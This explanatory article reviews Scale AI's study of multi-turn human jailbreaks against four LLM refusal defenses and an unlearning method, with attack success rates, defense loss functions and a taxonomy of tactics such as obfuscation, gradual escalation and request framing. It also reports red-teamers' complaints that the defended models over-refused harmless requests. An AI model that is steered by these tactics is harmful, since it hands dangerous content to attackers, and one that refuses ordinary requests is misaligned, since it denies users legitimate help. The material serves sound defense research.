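# Scale AI's 2024 Study of Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks

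## The defenses and how the study attacked them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write malware, fraud scripts and abuse. Developers therefore use refusal training, in which they show a model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjust it until it declines such requests. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets the model to produce harmful content anyway. By mid-2024, several research groups had published defenses, which are changes to a model or system meant to keep it from giving harmful answers under attack. Some reported that the standard attacks now worked only a few percent of the time.

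In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four jailbreak defenses using experienced red-teamers, people who attack models, with permission, to find their weaknesses. The red-teamers chatted with each defended model over several messages and got the harmful answer for between half and nine tenths of the test requests, depending on the defense. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing to AI developers, released the work on 27 August 2024, and Li and colleagues presented it that December at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

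### Why the usual tests were automated

Researchers score a defense by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtained the harmful answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a single request y as

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where x₁ to x_N are the inputs that the attack generates, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to one of them, and c is the judge, which returns 1 if the answer carries out the request and 0 if it does not. The formula looks more settled than the practice was. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers, and found that the length at which a tester cuts off the model's answer could by itself change the ASR by up to 30%.

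An ASR also means little without its threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can see and do and what resources he has. For example, circuit breakers is one of the defenses in the Scale study. Its developers had tested it on a Llama 3 model against an attacker who bypasses text and adjusts the numerical vectors into which the model converts its input, and they reported an ASR of 9.6%. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made a few simple changes to that kind of attack and reached 100%. But such an attacker has to run the model on his own hardware, so the result is weak evidence of what someone typing into a chat window could do.

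The usual threat model in mid-2024 was an automated, single-turn attack, in which an algorithm sends one message. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) write in *JailbreakBench* that early jailbreaks were written by hand, and that research "largely pivoted" to automation because collecting them took so much time. Mazeika and colleagues similarly complain that the manual red-teaming AI companies relied on cannot cover the range of situations a model may encounter. Li and colleagues say that human red-teaming also costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, which is probably why most defense papers had not used it.

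Single-turn attacks are also easier to repeat. A researcher can store a successful prompt, publish it and send it unchanged to the next model. A conversation is harder to replay because each message responds to what the model has just written. Chao and colleagues built their benchmark around stored prompts and an inexpensive testing process that doesn't require local graphics processors. Their formal statement of the problem fits the single-turn case, with one prompt and one answer: find a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, where G is the harmful goal.

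The convention persists in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to bypass safeguards, tests only "a single, stateless interaction", and leaves multi-turn attacks to later versions.

### HarmBench and the six automated attacks

Li and colleagues took their test requests from HarmBench, a benchmark Mazeika and colleagues released in February 2024. Nathaniel Li and Zifan Wang worked on both the benchmark and the Scale study. HarmBench contains 510 harmful "behaviors", which are descriptions of things a model should not do. Its makers wrote them after condensing the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and reserved 410 as a test set that nobody may use to tune an attack or a defense. The Scale study used 240 of those: 160 standard behaviors, which are self-contained requests, and 80 contextual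 ones, which include background text that makes the request more specific. It left out requests for copyrighted text and those involving images.

Of the 240 requests, misinformation, illegal activities and cybercrime account for more than 50 each, chemical and biological topics for 42, harassment for 21 and a general category for 18. The contextual requests are probably the more realistic ones. One of HarmBench's authors tried to satisfy 20 contextual requests with a search engine, spending ten minutes on each, and failed every time, but succeeded with half of the requests sampled from an older dataset.

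HarmBench counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tries to do what the request describes, so buggy malware still counts. The attack success rate (ASR) therefore reflects a model's willingness to comply, not its competence or how much real damage its answers could do.

Against these requests Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks, with HarmBench's default settings. Four of them are black-box attacks by the study's account, meaning that they use only the model's outputs:

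- AutoDAN starts from jailbreak prompts that people have written and evolves them with a genetic algorithm.
- GPTFuzzer, which Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, modeled on a tool for finding software bugs, also begins with human-written templates and generates new ones from them.
- PAIR has a second language model write a prompt, look at the target's answer and revise the prompt.
- Zero-Shot has a second language model write prompts too, but without tuning them to the target.

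The other two are white-box attacks, which need the model's weights:

- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) appends a string of tokens, the word fragments that models read, and optimizes it to make a compliant opening more probable.
- AutoPrompt optimizes an appended string in much the same way, but picks its candidate changes differently.

The division between the two groups is not entirely firm, since the paper describing one of the four defenses lists AutoDAN as white-box. Automated attacks can also be slow. GCG needed about 20 minutes on a data-center GPU to produce one test input for a model with seven billion parameters.

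The study reports a score for each of the six automated attacks and for an ensemble of them, which counts a request as broken if any of the six broke it. Li and colleagues label the ensemble "Pass@6" on Scale AI's page for the study. The ensemble score is fairer to compare with the human results than any single attack's score, because several people may attempt the same request.

### The four defenses

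Three of the defenses were open to inspection and ran on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model whose weights Meta had released. The fourth, CYGNET, is a closed product built on the same model.

**Circuit breakers (RR).** *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) addresses a weakness of refusal training, which teaches a model to begin with a refusal but leaves its capacity for harmful output intact. An attack that gets past the refusal therefore meets no further defense. The paper's method, representation rerouting (RR), works on the model's representations, the internal activations that arise as it reads and writes text. Training adjusts one copy of the model using two sets of examples, with a frozen copy of the original as the reference.

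The first set contains harmful text. Write h₀(x) for the original model's representation of a text x, and h₁(x) for that of the model in training. The rerouting loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(h₀(x), h₁(x)))

The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so training pushes the new representation away from the old one only until they are at right angles. The model can then no longer continue the harmful text normally, and tends to produce a refusal or gibberish.

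The second set contains ordinary conversations, and for Llama 3 also examples of correct refusals. Here training penalizes any movement at all:

retain loss = ‖h₀(x) − h₁(x)‖₂

which is the plain distance between the two representations. The total is a weighted sum. At training step t of T the rerouting loss has weight α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has weight αt/2T, where α is a constant. So the process begins with disruption alone and finishes with the two terms in balance.

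Because Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, Zou and colleagues deleted the requests from many of the harmful training examples and kept only the answers, so that training would act on the model's state after its refusal has failed. They argue that this makes the defense independent of the attack, because the model represents a harmful answer similarly however the user obtained it. Over ten test conditions, most of them attacks, the average ASR fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss on general benchmarks. But the argument holds only if the training examples cover the harmful states that matter. When they trained on one category of harm at a time, protection in the other categories depended on how similar those categories were to the training data.

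**Latent adversarial training (LAT).** Ordinary adversarial training feeds a model hostile inputs and teaches it to refuse them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, move the hostility inside the model. Split the network into a first part f, which turns a prompt x into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an answer. Training then alternates between two steps:

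1. An adversary looks for a small disturbance δ that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible, by minimizing loss(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer).
2. With that disturbance in place, training changes the model's weights to make a refusal likely, by minimizing loss(g(f(x) + δ), refusal).

A limit on the size of δ keeps the adversary from scrambling the model. The adversary disturbs several layers at once, but only the prompt's activations. The idea is that many different jailbreaks may affect the activations in similar ways, so a model that withstands these disturbances would also withstand new jailbreaks. To preserve normal behavior in the Llama 3 version, Sheshadri and colleagues penalized the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's predictions on harmless conversations differ from the original's. They also combined LAT with refusal training and with a related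 method that disturbs the input vectors.

None of their six attacks succeeded more than 6.8% of the time on this model. They also tried to jailbreak it by hand and found this relatively hard, but some prompting strategies worked, a small sign in the defense's own paper that patient people might get past it.

**DERTA.** The third method deals with where in an answer a model can refuse. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024) sent 800 attack prompts to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Words of refusal appeared within the first five tokens in 478 answers and later in two. Developers' safety training examples also always put the refusal at the start, so a model gets almost no training in how to stop once it has started to comply.

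DERTA (decoupled refusal training) supplies that experience. Each training example has a harmful request q, a safe answer r and a harmful answer r̂, and the loss has two parts:

loss = −log P(r | q, first k tokens of r̂) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | q, tokens of r̂ before position t)

In the first part of training, the model receives an opening of random length from the harmful answer and learns to continue with the safe one. The second part raises the probability of an apology at every token position in the harmful answer. Neither part trains the model to predict the harmful tokens, so it does not learn to write them.

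On a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, the average ASR over six attacks fell from 70.6% to 8.8%. But the model also became overcautious, refusing 64% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Yuan and colleagues reduced this to 18% by adding 200 such questions to the training data. Their main tests used base models, which had no earlier instruction tuning, so their figures do not apply directly to the Llama-3-8B-Instruct version in the Scale study.

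**CYGNET.** Gray Swan AI, where several of the circuit-breaker researchers worked, built CYGNET by combining circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations. Outsiders know little else about how it was built. Zou and colleagues reported an ASR of 0% for it under every attack they tried except the one on input vectors, which reached 7.9%. Gray Swan's *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet* offers the model through a chat page and an API, and concedes that no existing model can guarantee absolute safety.

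Scale's red-teamers attacked CYGNET through the API between 27 July and 7 August 2024, with Gray Swan's permission. The chat page ended a conversation once the circuit breaker tripped, but the API did not. Li and colleagues therefore counted only jailbreaks that came before that point in their main result, to match what a chat user could do. They took the figures for automated attacks on CYGNET from Zou and colleagues instead of running those attacks themselves.

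All four defenses target harmful output in general. Li and colleagues left out defenses trained against one particular attack, such as HarmBench's own, which learns from GCG. They also used no guard models (separate models that screen inputs and outputs) or other filters. Companies seldom deploy a model without such filters, and Mazeika and colleagues describe filtering as the most widely used defense in production. The study therefore provides direct evidence about defended models but only indirect evidence about the products that contain them.

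The defenses' developers had claimed little about multi-turn conversations. Zou and colleagues limit their conclusion to single-turn conversations. Yuan and colleagues trained on single-turn data and believed that their method would extend to longer dialogues, but they list this among the things they had not verified. None of the six attacks in the LAT paper spans several messages. The experiments behind these papers' claims of robustness therefore did not cover multi-turn conversations.

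### The human procedure

The threat model treated the human attackers as ordinary users, who could exchange as many messages with the model as they liked in a chat window. They could not see the model's internals or the probabilities it gave to its words, rewrite its earlier replies, or prefill an answer by writing its first words and leaving the model to continue. An API often allows some of these things, and prefilling had been very effective against undefended models. Unlike users of many chat products, the attackers could choose among three temperature settings (0, 0.5 and 1), which control how random the model's word choices are. In their comments, the attackers also mention "forking" a conversation that a refusal had spoiled, which meant going back to an earlier point and continuing differently.

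For each of the 240 requests, and for each defense, the work went through these stages:

1. A first red-teamer attacks the model for at most 30 minutes and rates the result as failed, partially successful or fully successful. A partial success answers some parts of the request and leaves out others.
2. If the success is only partial, a second red-teamer starts again from nothing, also for up to 30 minutes and without information about the first attempt.
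3. A reviewer checks any full success against the criteria in HarmBench's judging prompt.
4. If the reviewer rejects it, a third red-teamer makes a fresh attempt on the same terms. A second reviewer then approves or discards the outcome, and the request gets no further attempts.
5. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applies the HarmBench criteria to every reply in an approved conversation. The jailbreak counts only if GPT-4o finds at least one of the replies harmful.

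A request could thus face up to 90 minutes of attack by three people, none of whom learned from the others. They could send any number of messages in that time. The last stage could only remove successes, so the human ASR is conservative as far as scoring goes. In a further test on a model that had undergone machine unlearning, the researchers dropped the 30-minute limit and graded the answers by hand.

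The red-teamers were much more skilled than ordinary users. The vast majority had done pre-release testing on at least three leading language models and two that also handle images. All were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with a university degree, and a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity at university level. At least six of them worked on each defense, though not always the same six. They also had a shared stock of tactics from dozens of Scale's commercial red-teaming projects. The threat model therefore assumes a realistic level of access but a high level of expertise, closer to that of a practiced and determined attacker.

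Crescendo, an existing multi-turn attack, would have fitted the setting well. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) had described it in April. The attack opens with harmless questions and escalates gradually, building on the model's own replies. Li and colleagues call their threat model closely related to it, but they left Crescendo out because nobody had released code for it by the time of their evaluation. As a result, every algorithm in the comparison was limited to a single message.

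## What the human attackers achieved against refusal and unlearning defenses

People broke all four refusal defenses more often than the algorithms did, but by very different margins. Li and colleagues give these attack success rates (ASRs) for the 240 HarmBench requests, along with the average time that a successful human attack took:

| Defense | Human red-teamers | Ensemble automated attack | Best single automated attack | Mean time per human success |
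|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% (PAIR) | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% (PAIR) | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% (GCG) | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (CYGNET's own paper) | 0% (CYGNET's own paper) | 16.5 minutes |

Li and colleagues warn against directly comparing the human and automated figures for CYGNET. The automated figures, all zeros, come from Zou and colleagues and cover only three of the six algorithms in the ensemble (AutoDAN, GCG and PAIR). Scale may also have used a different system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation).

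To see how much chance could matter, take RR. Its 51.7% corresponds to 124 broken requests out of 240, and the ensemble's 8.3% to 20. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n requests is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.517 × 0.483 / 240) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 percentage points. That puts the 95% interval for the human figure at roughly 45% to 58%, against 5% to 13% for the ensemble. Even DERTA's gap of 19.6 points, or 47 requests, is too wide to be an accident of which requests HarmBench happens to contain. But these intervals leave out the luck of the draw in attackers. Another group of red-teamers might have done noticeably better or worse.

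In their abstract, Li and colleagues say that human attacks exceeded 70% ASR against defenses that report single-digit ASRs under automated attack. That is a fair description of LAT and only just true of CYGNET, where people broke 169 of 240 requests (168 would be exactly 70%). Human attacks also exceeded 70% against DERTA, but its single-digit figure is the 8.8% that its developers measured on a much larger model. In Scale's own runs, each of the six algorithms broke at least 16.2% of the requests on DERTA, and together they broke more than two thirds, so DERTA was already weak against single-turn attacks. The 70% claim is not true of RR, which people broke only about half the time. The average human ASR over the four defenses is 71%, which may be the figure the abstract refers to.

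RR was the hardest defense to break, yet successful attacks against it took less time on average than those against LAT or CYGNET. These averages are a poor measure of difficulty because they exclude failed attacks. A defense that stopped every difficult request but failed quickly on easy ones would have a low ASR and a short average time.

Of the successful attacks, 91.6% needed more than one message. Scale released a dataset of successful attacks, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), after removing many of the conversations on biological, chemical and cyber topics. It contains 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, or about 5.4 prompts per conversation. The red-teamers labeled each success with one main tactic. Li and colleagues single out three categories that worked against every defense: burying the harmful content in harmless material, approaching it through a series of innocent-looking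 messages, and asking for it directly.

### CYGNET and RR change places

CYGNET and RR both use circuit breakers, and CYGNET was the more robust of the two under automated attack. Yet people broke CYGNET on 45 more requests than they broke RR on. Li and colleagues conclude that a defense's attack success rate under automated attack is not necessarily a good proxy for how well it will withstand people. Human and automated attackers also had difficulty with different kinds of requests. Harassment and bullying requests, for instance, were harder for the algorithms than for the red-teamers, although that category is small.

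The reversal is less certain because practice may account for part of the 19-point difference. The group of red-teamers changed from defense to defense, and their comments indicate that some worked on CYGNET after an earlier model that answered in gibberish, probably RR. Practice does not explain how a model with an ASR of zero in its developers' tests was jailbroken on 169 requests.

That figure is also the stricter of two counts. It excludes 17 requests that red-teamers broke only by continuing through the API after the circuit breaker had fired. Including them brings the total to 186 requests, or 77.5%. The higher figure would apply to a product built on the API that let such conversations continue.

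### Complaints about refused harmless requests

In an optional survey, several red-teamers complained that the defended models were too cautious. One wrote that RR made normal conversation impossible by producing gibberish in response to certain key words. Others found that CYGNET would not discuss some simple, harmless things, and that LAT sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after refusing a harmful one. One said they would not want to use any of these models because the models were "all TOO safe".

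The red-teamers gave no rate in their remarks, and they spent their sessions steering conversations toward forbidden subjects. Their remarks seem to conflict with the circuit-breakers paper, which reported almost no loss on general benchmarks. Both could be right, because benchmark questions are isolated, whereas the red-teamers often asked harmless questions in the middle of a suspicious conversation. If their experience is typical, the defenses made the models less useful and still failed on more than half of the harmful requests.

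### RMU and the biosecurity test

Unlike refusal training, machine unlearning is meant to remove harmful knowledge from a model while keeping its other abilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that this makes a model inherently safer, because a jailbreak cannot extract what the model does not know. (Nathaniel Li is the first author of both that paper and the Scale study.)

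WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a benchmark of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP-Bio is the biosecurity part. To avoid helping attackers, the benchmark's makers asked about knowledge close to the dangerous material and left out the most sensitive questions. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

The Scale study tested an unlearning method from the same project, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It needs a forget set of texts on the hazardous subject and a retain set of ordinary texts. As before, h₀(x) and h₁(x) are the representations of a text x in the original model and in the model in training, here at one chosen layer. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains, RMU pushes the representations of hazardous text toward a random target, c·u, and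 holds those of ordinary text near their original values:

forget loss = average over the forget set of ‖h₁(x) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over the retain set of ‖h₁(x) − h₀(x)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

Here u is a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training, c sets the size of the target, and α sets how much the retain loss counts. The forget loss pushes the model's representation of every hazardous text toward the same meaningless point. The later layers then lack meaningful input, so the model tends to write gibberish. The circuit-breaker loss is similar, but it doesn't push harmful representations toward a particular point.

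Li and colleagues applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and it appeared to work on multiple-choice questions. The model's score on WMDP-Bio fell from 70.7% to 28.0%, close to guessing, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.8% to 61.3%.

Li and colleagues then sampled 43 WMDP-Bio questions and rewrote them so that the model had to answer in its own words. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and found 30 minutes too short, so the researchers lifted the time limit, let them choose which questions to attack, and ended the experiment after 240 total hours of work. The researchers graded the answers by hand because the HarmBench judging prompt is not suited to technical biology.

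People recovered the answers to 22 of the 43 questions (51.2%), while the ensemble of automated attacks recovered 11 (25.6%). AutoPrompt and GPTFuzzer recovered five each (11.6%), GCG four, AutoDAN two, and PAIR and Zero-Shot one each. People therefore led the best single algorithm by 39.6 points, or 17 questions, and the ensemble by 25.6 points, or 11 questions. Because there were only 43 questions, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 35% to 67% for people and 14% to 41% for the ensemble. The human lead is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

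Recovering this knowledge was also slow. The average successful submission took 20.5 minutes, so the 22 successes took about seven and a half hours in total. If that average covers all the work behind each success, the red-teamers spent more than 230 hours on failed attempts. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers may need expertise in the subject to do better.

The 51.2% success rate against unlearning is not comparable with the HarmBench results. Li and colleagues tell readers not to compare the two, although they once remark that 51.2% is lower than every HarmBench figure. In the unlearning test, the red-teamers had far more time and could choose their questions, and the grading was different. Success probably also meant something different, since a HarmBench request counts as broken if the model clearly tries to comply, however badly, whereas recovering knowledge presumably requires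 a correct answer. The 51.2% is also not the share of "removed" knowledge that was recovered, because the multiple-choice scores do not show how many of the 43 questions the original model could have answered in its own words.

### Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

Strictly, a model has forgotten something only if it is equivalent to a model retrained without the relevant data. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed the main families of gradient-based methods in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and found none that meets this standard. But a method that falls short could still remove most of what matters, so it is more useful to ask how much knowledge remains.

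Much of a model's hazardous knowledge survives unlearning, according to Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They studied the RMU model released by the method's developers, which is based on Zephyr-7B, a different model from the one Scale used. Unlike Scale's red-teamers, they had access to the weights. The model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning and 29.9% afterward. Brief further training on ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material, raised its score to 61.6%. Ten such examples can hardly teach a model the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge seems to have survived. The same training raised the score of a model with ordinary safety training from 27.9% to 57.0%. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning, like refusal training, mainly obscures knowledge.

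In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) question how much such tests prove, arguing that a test can teach the model the knowledge it is supposed to detect. In one experiment, they trained a model on questions about some fictitious authors, and it did better on questions about other fictitious authors, even though the two groups had no facts in common. The benchmark evidently contains patterns that carry over from one group to the other. Training on a retain set might likewise raise a model's score on a forget set without uncovering any hidden knowledge.

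They make a similar point about another of Łucki and colleagues' attacks, which places an optimized string of 100 tokens before each question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

while recording the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes

1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

So the string could hold all the answers that it appears to recover. This doesn't show that it does, and Łucki and colleagues optimized theirs on only six questions. But Feng and colleagues optimized a string on seven questions, using a copy of a small model that they had overfitted to the test, and the string raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried answers, or it may only have made the model better at multiple choice. Either way, a higher score under attack does not establish that the model had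 the knowledge beforehand.

The form of the answer also made a large difference. Under Łucki and colleagues' string attack, Feng and colleagues scored the unlearned model at 53.9% by its choice of letter but 26.3% by the answers it wrote. They conclude that current evaluations may both overstate and understate the success of unlearning.

Scale's experiment stands up fairly well to these objections. Its questions called for written answers, which is what a malicious user would want, and no algorithm tuned the human attacks on sample questions. The red-teamers could still have given the model facts during a long conversation, but people without biosecurity training knew few relevant facts unless they looked them up.

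Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, also looked at written answers, this time about fictitious authors. They taught a model the authors' biographies, used four methods, including RMU, to make it forget two of them, and had a second language model try to draw the facts out. These attempts succeeded between 72.8% and 84.3% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% for a model without unlearning. The gap is small, but the scoring was rough. An answer counted as a success if its leakage score reached just 0.2, and the researchers agreed with seven of the ten automated judgments they checked by hand.

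RMU did much better in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026). The paper's benchmark, WMDP++, adds automated attacks to the original multiple-choice test, along with "boundary" questions, which are safe but close in subject to the hazardous ones. On a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, RMU cut the biosecurity score from 69.1% to 25.0%, and the most effective of three attacks raised it only to 28.1%. With another method, simNPO, the score was 26.1% before the attacks but reached 60.1% under them. One of the three attacks was Crescendo, the multi-turn attack missing from Scale's comparison, and under it the RMU model scored no better than guessing.

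The unlearning that made the RMU model this robust also lowered its score on the boundary questions from 100% to 26% and its MMLU score from 60% to 40%. Scale's RMU model had lost only 2.5 points on MMLU. Different settings may explain the gap. Scale set α to 5,000, while Diamant and colleagues report an α of 5, which would give the retain loss far less weight if the symbol means the same thing in both papers. They also tested the released Zephyr version of RMU, which kept nearly all of its general knowledge. Its biosecurity score rose from 31.7% to 36.4% under attack, and unlearning lowered its score on the boundary questions from 98% to 47%.

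## Whether the gap came from turns, people, effort or scoring

People broke more requests than the algorithms did in the Scale study, but the two also worked under different conditions, and the number of turns was only one of them:

| | Human red-teamers | Automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Any number of messages | One message |
| Use of replies | Read each reply and continue the conversation | PAIR revises its prompt after a reply, but starts afresh each time |
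| Repeat attempts | Up to three people per request, plus restarts | Six algorithms, pooled in the ensemble score |
| Temperature | Choice of 0, 0.5 or 1 | No choice |
| Limit on effort | Time | Steps or computation |
| Cost | Orders of magnitude higher | Low |
| Settings | Tactics chosen to suit each defense | HarmBench's defaults |
| Access | Chat only | Model weights, for GCG and AutoPrompt |
| Judging | Reviewers first, then GPT-4o | GPT-4o first, then a reviewer |

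Access to the weights favored the algorithms, but most other differences favored the people. Li and colleagues tell readers not to treat the results as "a one-to-one comparison with automated attacks" or as a claim that human red-teaming is superior. They add that controlling for cost might change the results.

The algorithms' default settings may matter more than they seem to, because nobody had tuned them to these defenses, whereas the red-teamers adjusted to each one. Those who attacked RR worked out which words made it produce gibberish and avoided them. One red-teamer switched tricks after finding that the one he or she had relied on against CYGNET almost never worked on LAT. The study therefore compares attacks that people adapted to each defense with algorithms used off the shelf. Temperature was probably less important. One red-teamer who attacked DERTA noticed no big differences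 between temperature settings.

### The order of judging

Human and automated attacks were both meant to count as successes only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o agreed. For automated attacks, GPT-4o screened the responses first, and people then reviewed the ones it flagged. For human attacks, people reviewed first, and GPT-4o then rejected between 5.7% (DERTA) and 11.6% (RR) of the jailbreaks they had approved. This is the main reason Li and colleagues call the human ASR a conservative lower bound. Without GPT-4o's check, it would have been roughly 58% instead of 51.7% on RR, and roughly 85% instead of 75.4% on LAT. Li and colleagues also point out that two people had to approve each human jailbreak, but only one had to approve an automated one.

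GPT-4o screened the algorithms' answers and could have missed successes by labeling harmful answers harmless. People reviewed 100 answers that it had labeled harmless and agreed with every label. Its mistakes were false positives. It often flagged partial answers, harmful answers unrelated to the request, and answers that merely repeated the background text.

According to Li and colleagues, GPT-4o judged 464 automated answers harmful before human review. The published attack success rates of the six algorithms on RR, LAT and DERTA also imply a total of exactly 464 successes (30, 30 and 404), as if the reviewers had rejected none. Either 464 is actually the count after review, or the published rates include answers that reviewers rejected, in which case the algorithms did worse than reported and the human lead was larger. Either way, the order of judging is unlikely to explain the gap.

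### What retries alone can do

Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3 and k = 3, this is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66. Two extra attempts would raise the ASR from 30% to 66% without any improvement in the attack.

The independence assumption is too simple, because a request that one attacker fails on is probably hard for the next one too. At the opposite extreme, attackers would always succeed on 30% of requests and never on the other 70%, so three attempts would achieve no more than one. Real attacks fall between these extremes. If the six algorithms had succeeded independently on DERTA, their separate ASRs would have combined to about 86%, but the ensemble's ASR was only 68.3%.

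*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from replaying the conversations in Scale's MHJ dataset on a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, classified 48.8% of the conversations as successful on a single try and 71.9% as successful at least once in five tries. If every conversation had the same 48.8% chance of working on each independent try, about 96.5% would have worked at least once in five. Even with ten tries, only 77.5% did.

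Scale's procedure also limited retries, since a request got no second attempt if the first person failed outright. Even if every request had received three independent attempts, reaching 51.7% on RR would have required each attempt to succeed about 21% of the time, four times the best algorithm's rate of 5.4%. On LAT, the required rate would have been 37%, compared with 5.8% for the best algorithm. Differences in difficulty between requests would raise these minimums.

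So the second and third attackers cannot account for the gap on those two defenses. But each 30-minute attempt contained many tries, because a red-teamer could go back and rephrase as often as time allowed. This calculation leaves out those tries, which may well have mattered more than the extra attackers.

### The conference reviewers' questions

ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, rejected the study. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) reprints the study's four reviews, which gave it scores of 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. The most favorable reviewer objected that the human attacks changed two things at once, since people wrote them and they could span several turns. This reviewer wanted to see how people would do with a single message, an experiment Li and colleagues also suggest for future work.

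About 8.4% of the successful HarmBench attacks, or some 57 conversations, needed just one message. This is weak evidence of how well the red-teamers could have done if limited to one message, because they were free to continue and had no reason to finish in one.

The least favorable reviewer complained that the attacks differed in timing and budget, and asked how other researchers could compare their defenses when red-teamers vary in skill. That is a real drawback, since another laboratory can rerun GCG but cannot test its defense with the same people.

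A third reviewer found it counterintuitive that direct requests worked against models trained to refuse them. One red-teamer listed direct requests among the tactics that were "pretty much unusable" against RR, while another found that they worked extremely well against CYGNET. A colleague noted that a conversation with CYGNET could continue after a refusal, so some direct requests may have succeeded when repeated, or after milder exchanges. Each conversation has only one tactic label, so the labels don't show whether this happened. None of the six algorithms sent the HarmBench request as written, so there is also no baseline for how often that would have worked.

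The same reviewer asked why people outperformed automated attacks, given that both use many of the same tactics. The study has no experiment that answers this.

### The MHJ dataset

In principle, MHJ could help with such questions. For each of its 537 conversations, it records the time taken and the temperature as well as the main tactic. It also includes a message in which the red-teamer explains the design of the attack and mentions other ideas they tried. Song and colleagues count between 2 and 34 turns in its multi-turn conversations. The tactics fall into seven categories:

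- **Direct Request:** asking openly for the harmful content.
- **Echoing:** asking the model to repeat, confirm or expand on a harmful statement.
- **Hidden Intention Streamline:** sending messages that seem harmless one by one but add up to a harmful request.
- **Injection:** supplying a specific input meant to produce a particular outcome.
- **Obfuscation:** burying harmful content in harmless symbols, questions, synonyms or data.
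- **Output Format:** asking for an answer in a specific style or format.
- **Request Framing:** giving the request a context, such as fiction or urgency, that makes the model more likely to comply.

Scale withheld many conversations on sensitive topics. It also withheld all of the models' replies, to keep dangerous information out of circulation and to comply with U.S. export controls. By the study's counts, about 700 jailbreaks succeeded, so roughly a quarter of them are missing from the release. Li, Han and colleagues offer the remaining prompts on application, for noncommercial research only. They considered the added risk low because many other collections of handwritten jailbreaks already circulate.

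MHJ contains only successful jailbreaks, so researchers can't use it to tell how often a tactic works. If one tactic succeeded 100 times in 1,000 attempts and another 20 times in 25, the first would appear five times as often in the dataset even though the second was far more reliable. The most favorable ICLR reviewer asked Scale to release the failed attempts, partly for this kind of analysis. The dataset also omits the models' replies, so researchers can't see what the red-teamers were reacting to.

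### Merging conversations into single prompts

One way to test whether turns matter is to take a successful conversation and remove them, as Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, did with MHJ. In a conversation, the model's last answer depends on the user's messages P₁ to Pₙ and on the model's own earlier replies:

Aₙ = LLM(P₁, A₁, P₂, A₂, …, Pₙ)

Their method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), puts all the user's messages into one prompt and drops the replies:

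A = LLM(P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ)

They tested both versions on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The merged prompts had attack success rates of 70.6% to 95.9%, depending on the model. These rates were up to 17.5 percentage points higher than those of the original conversations, and the merged prompts used less than half as many tokens on average.

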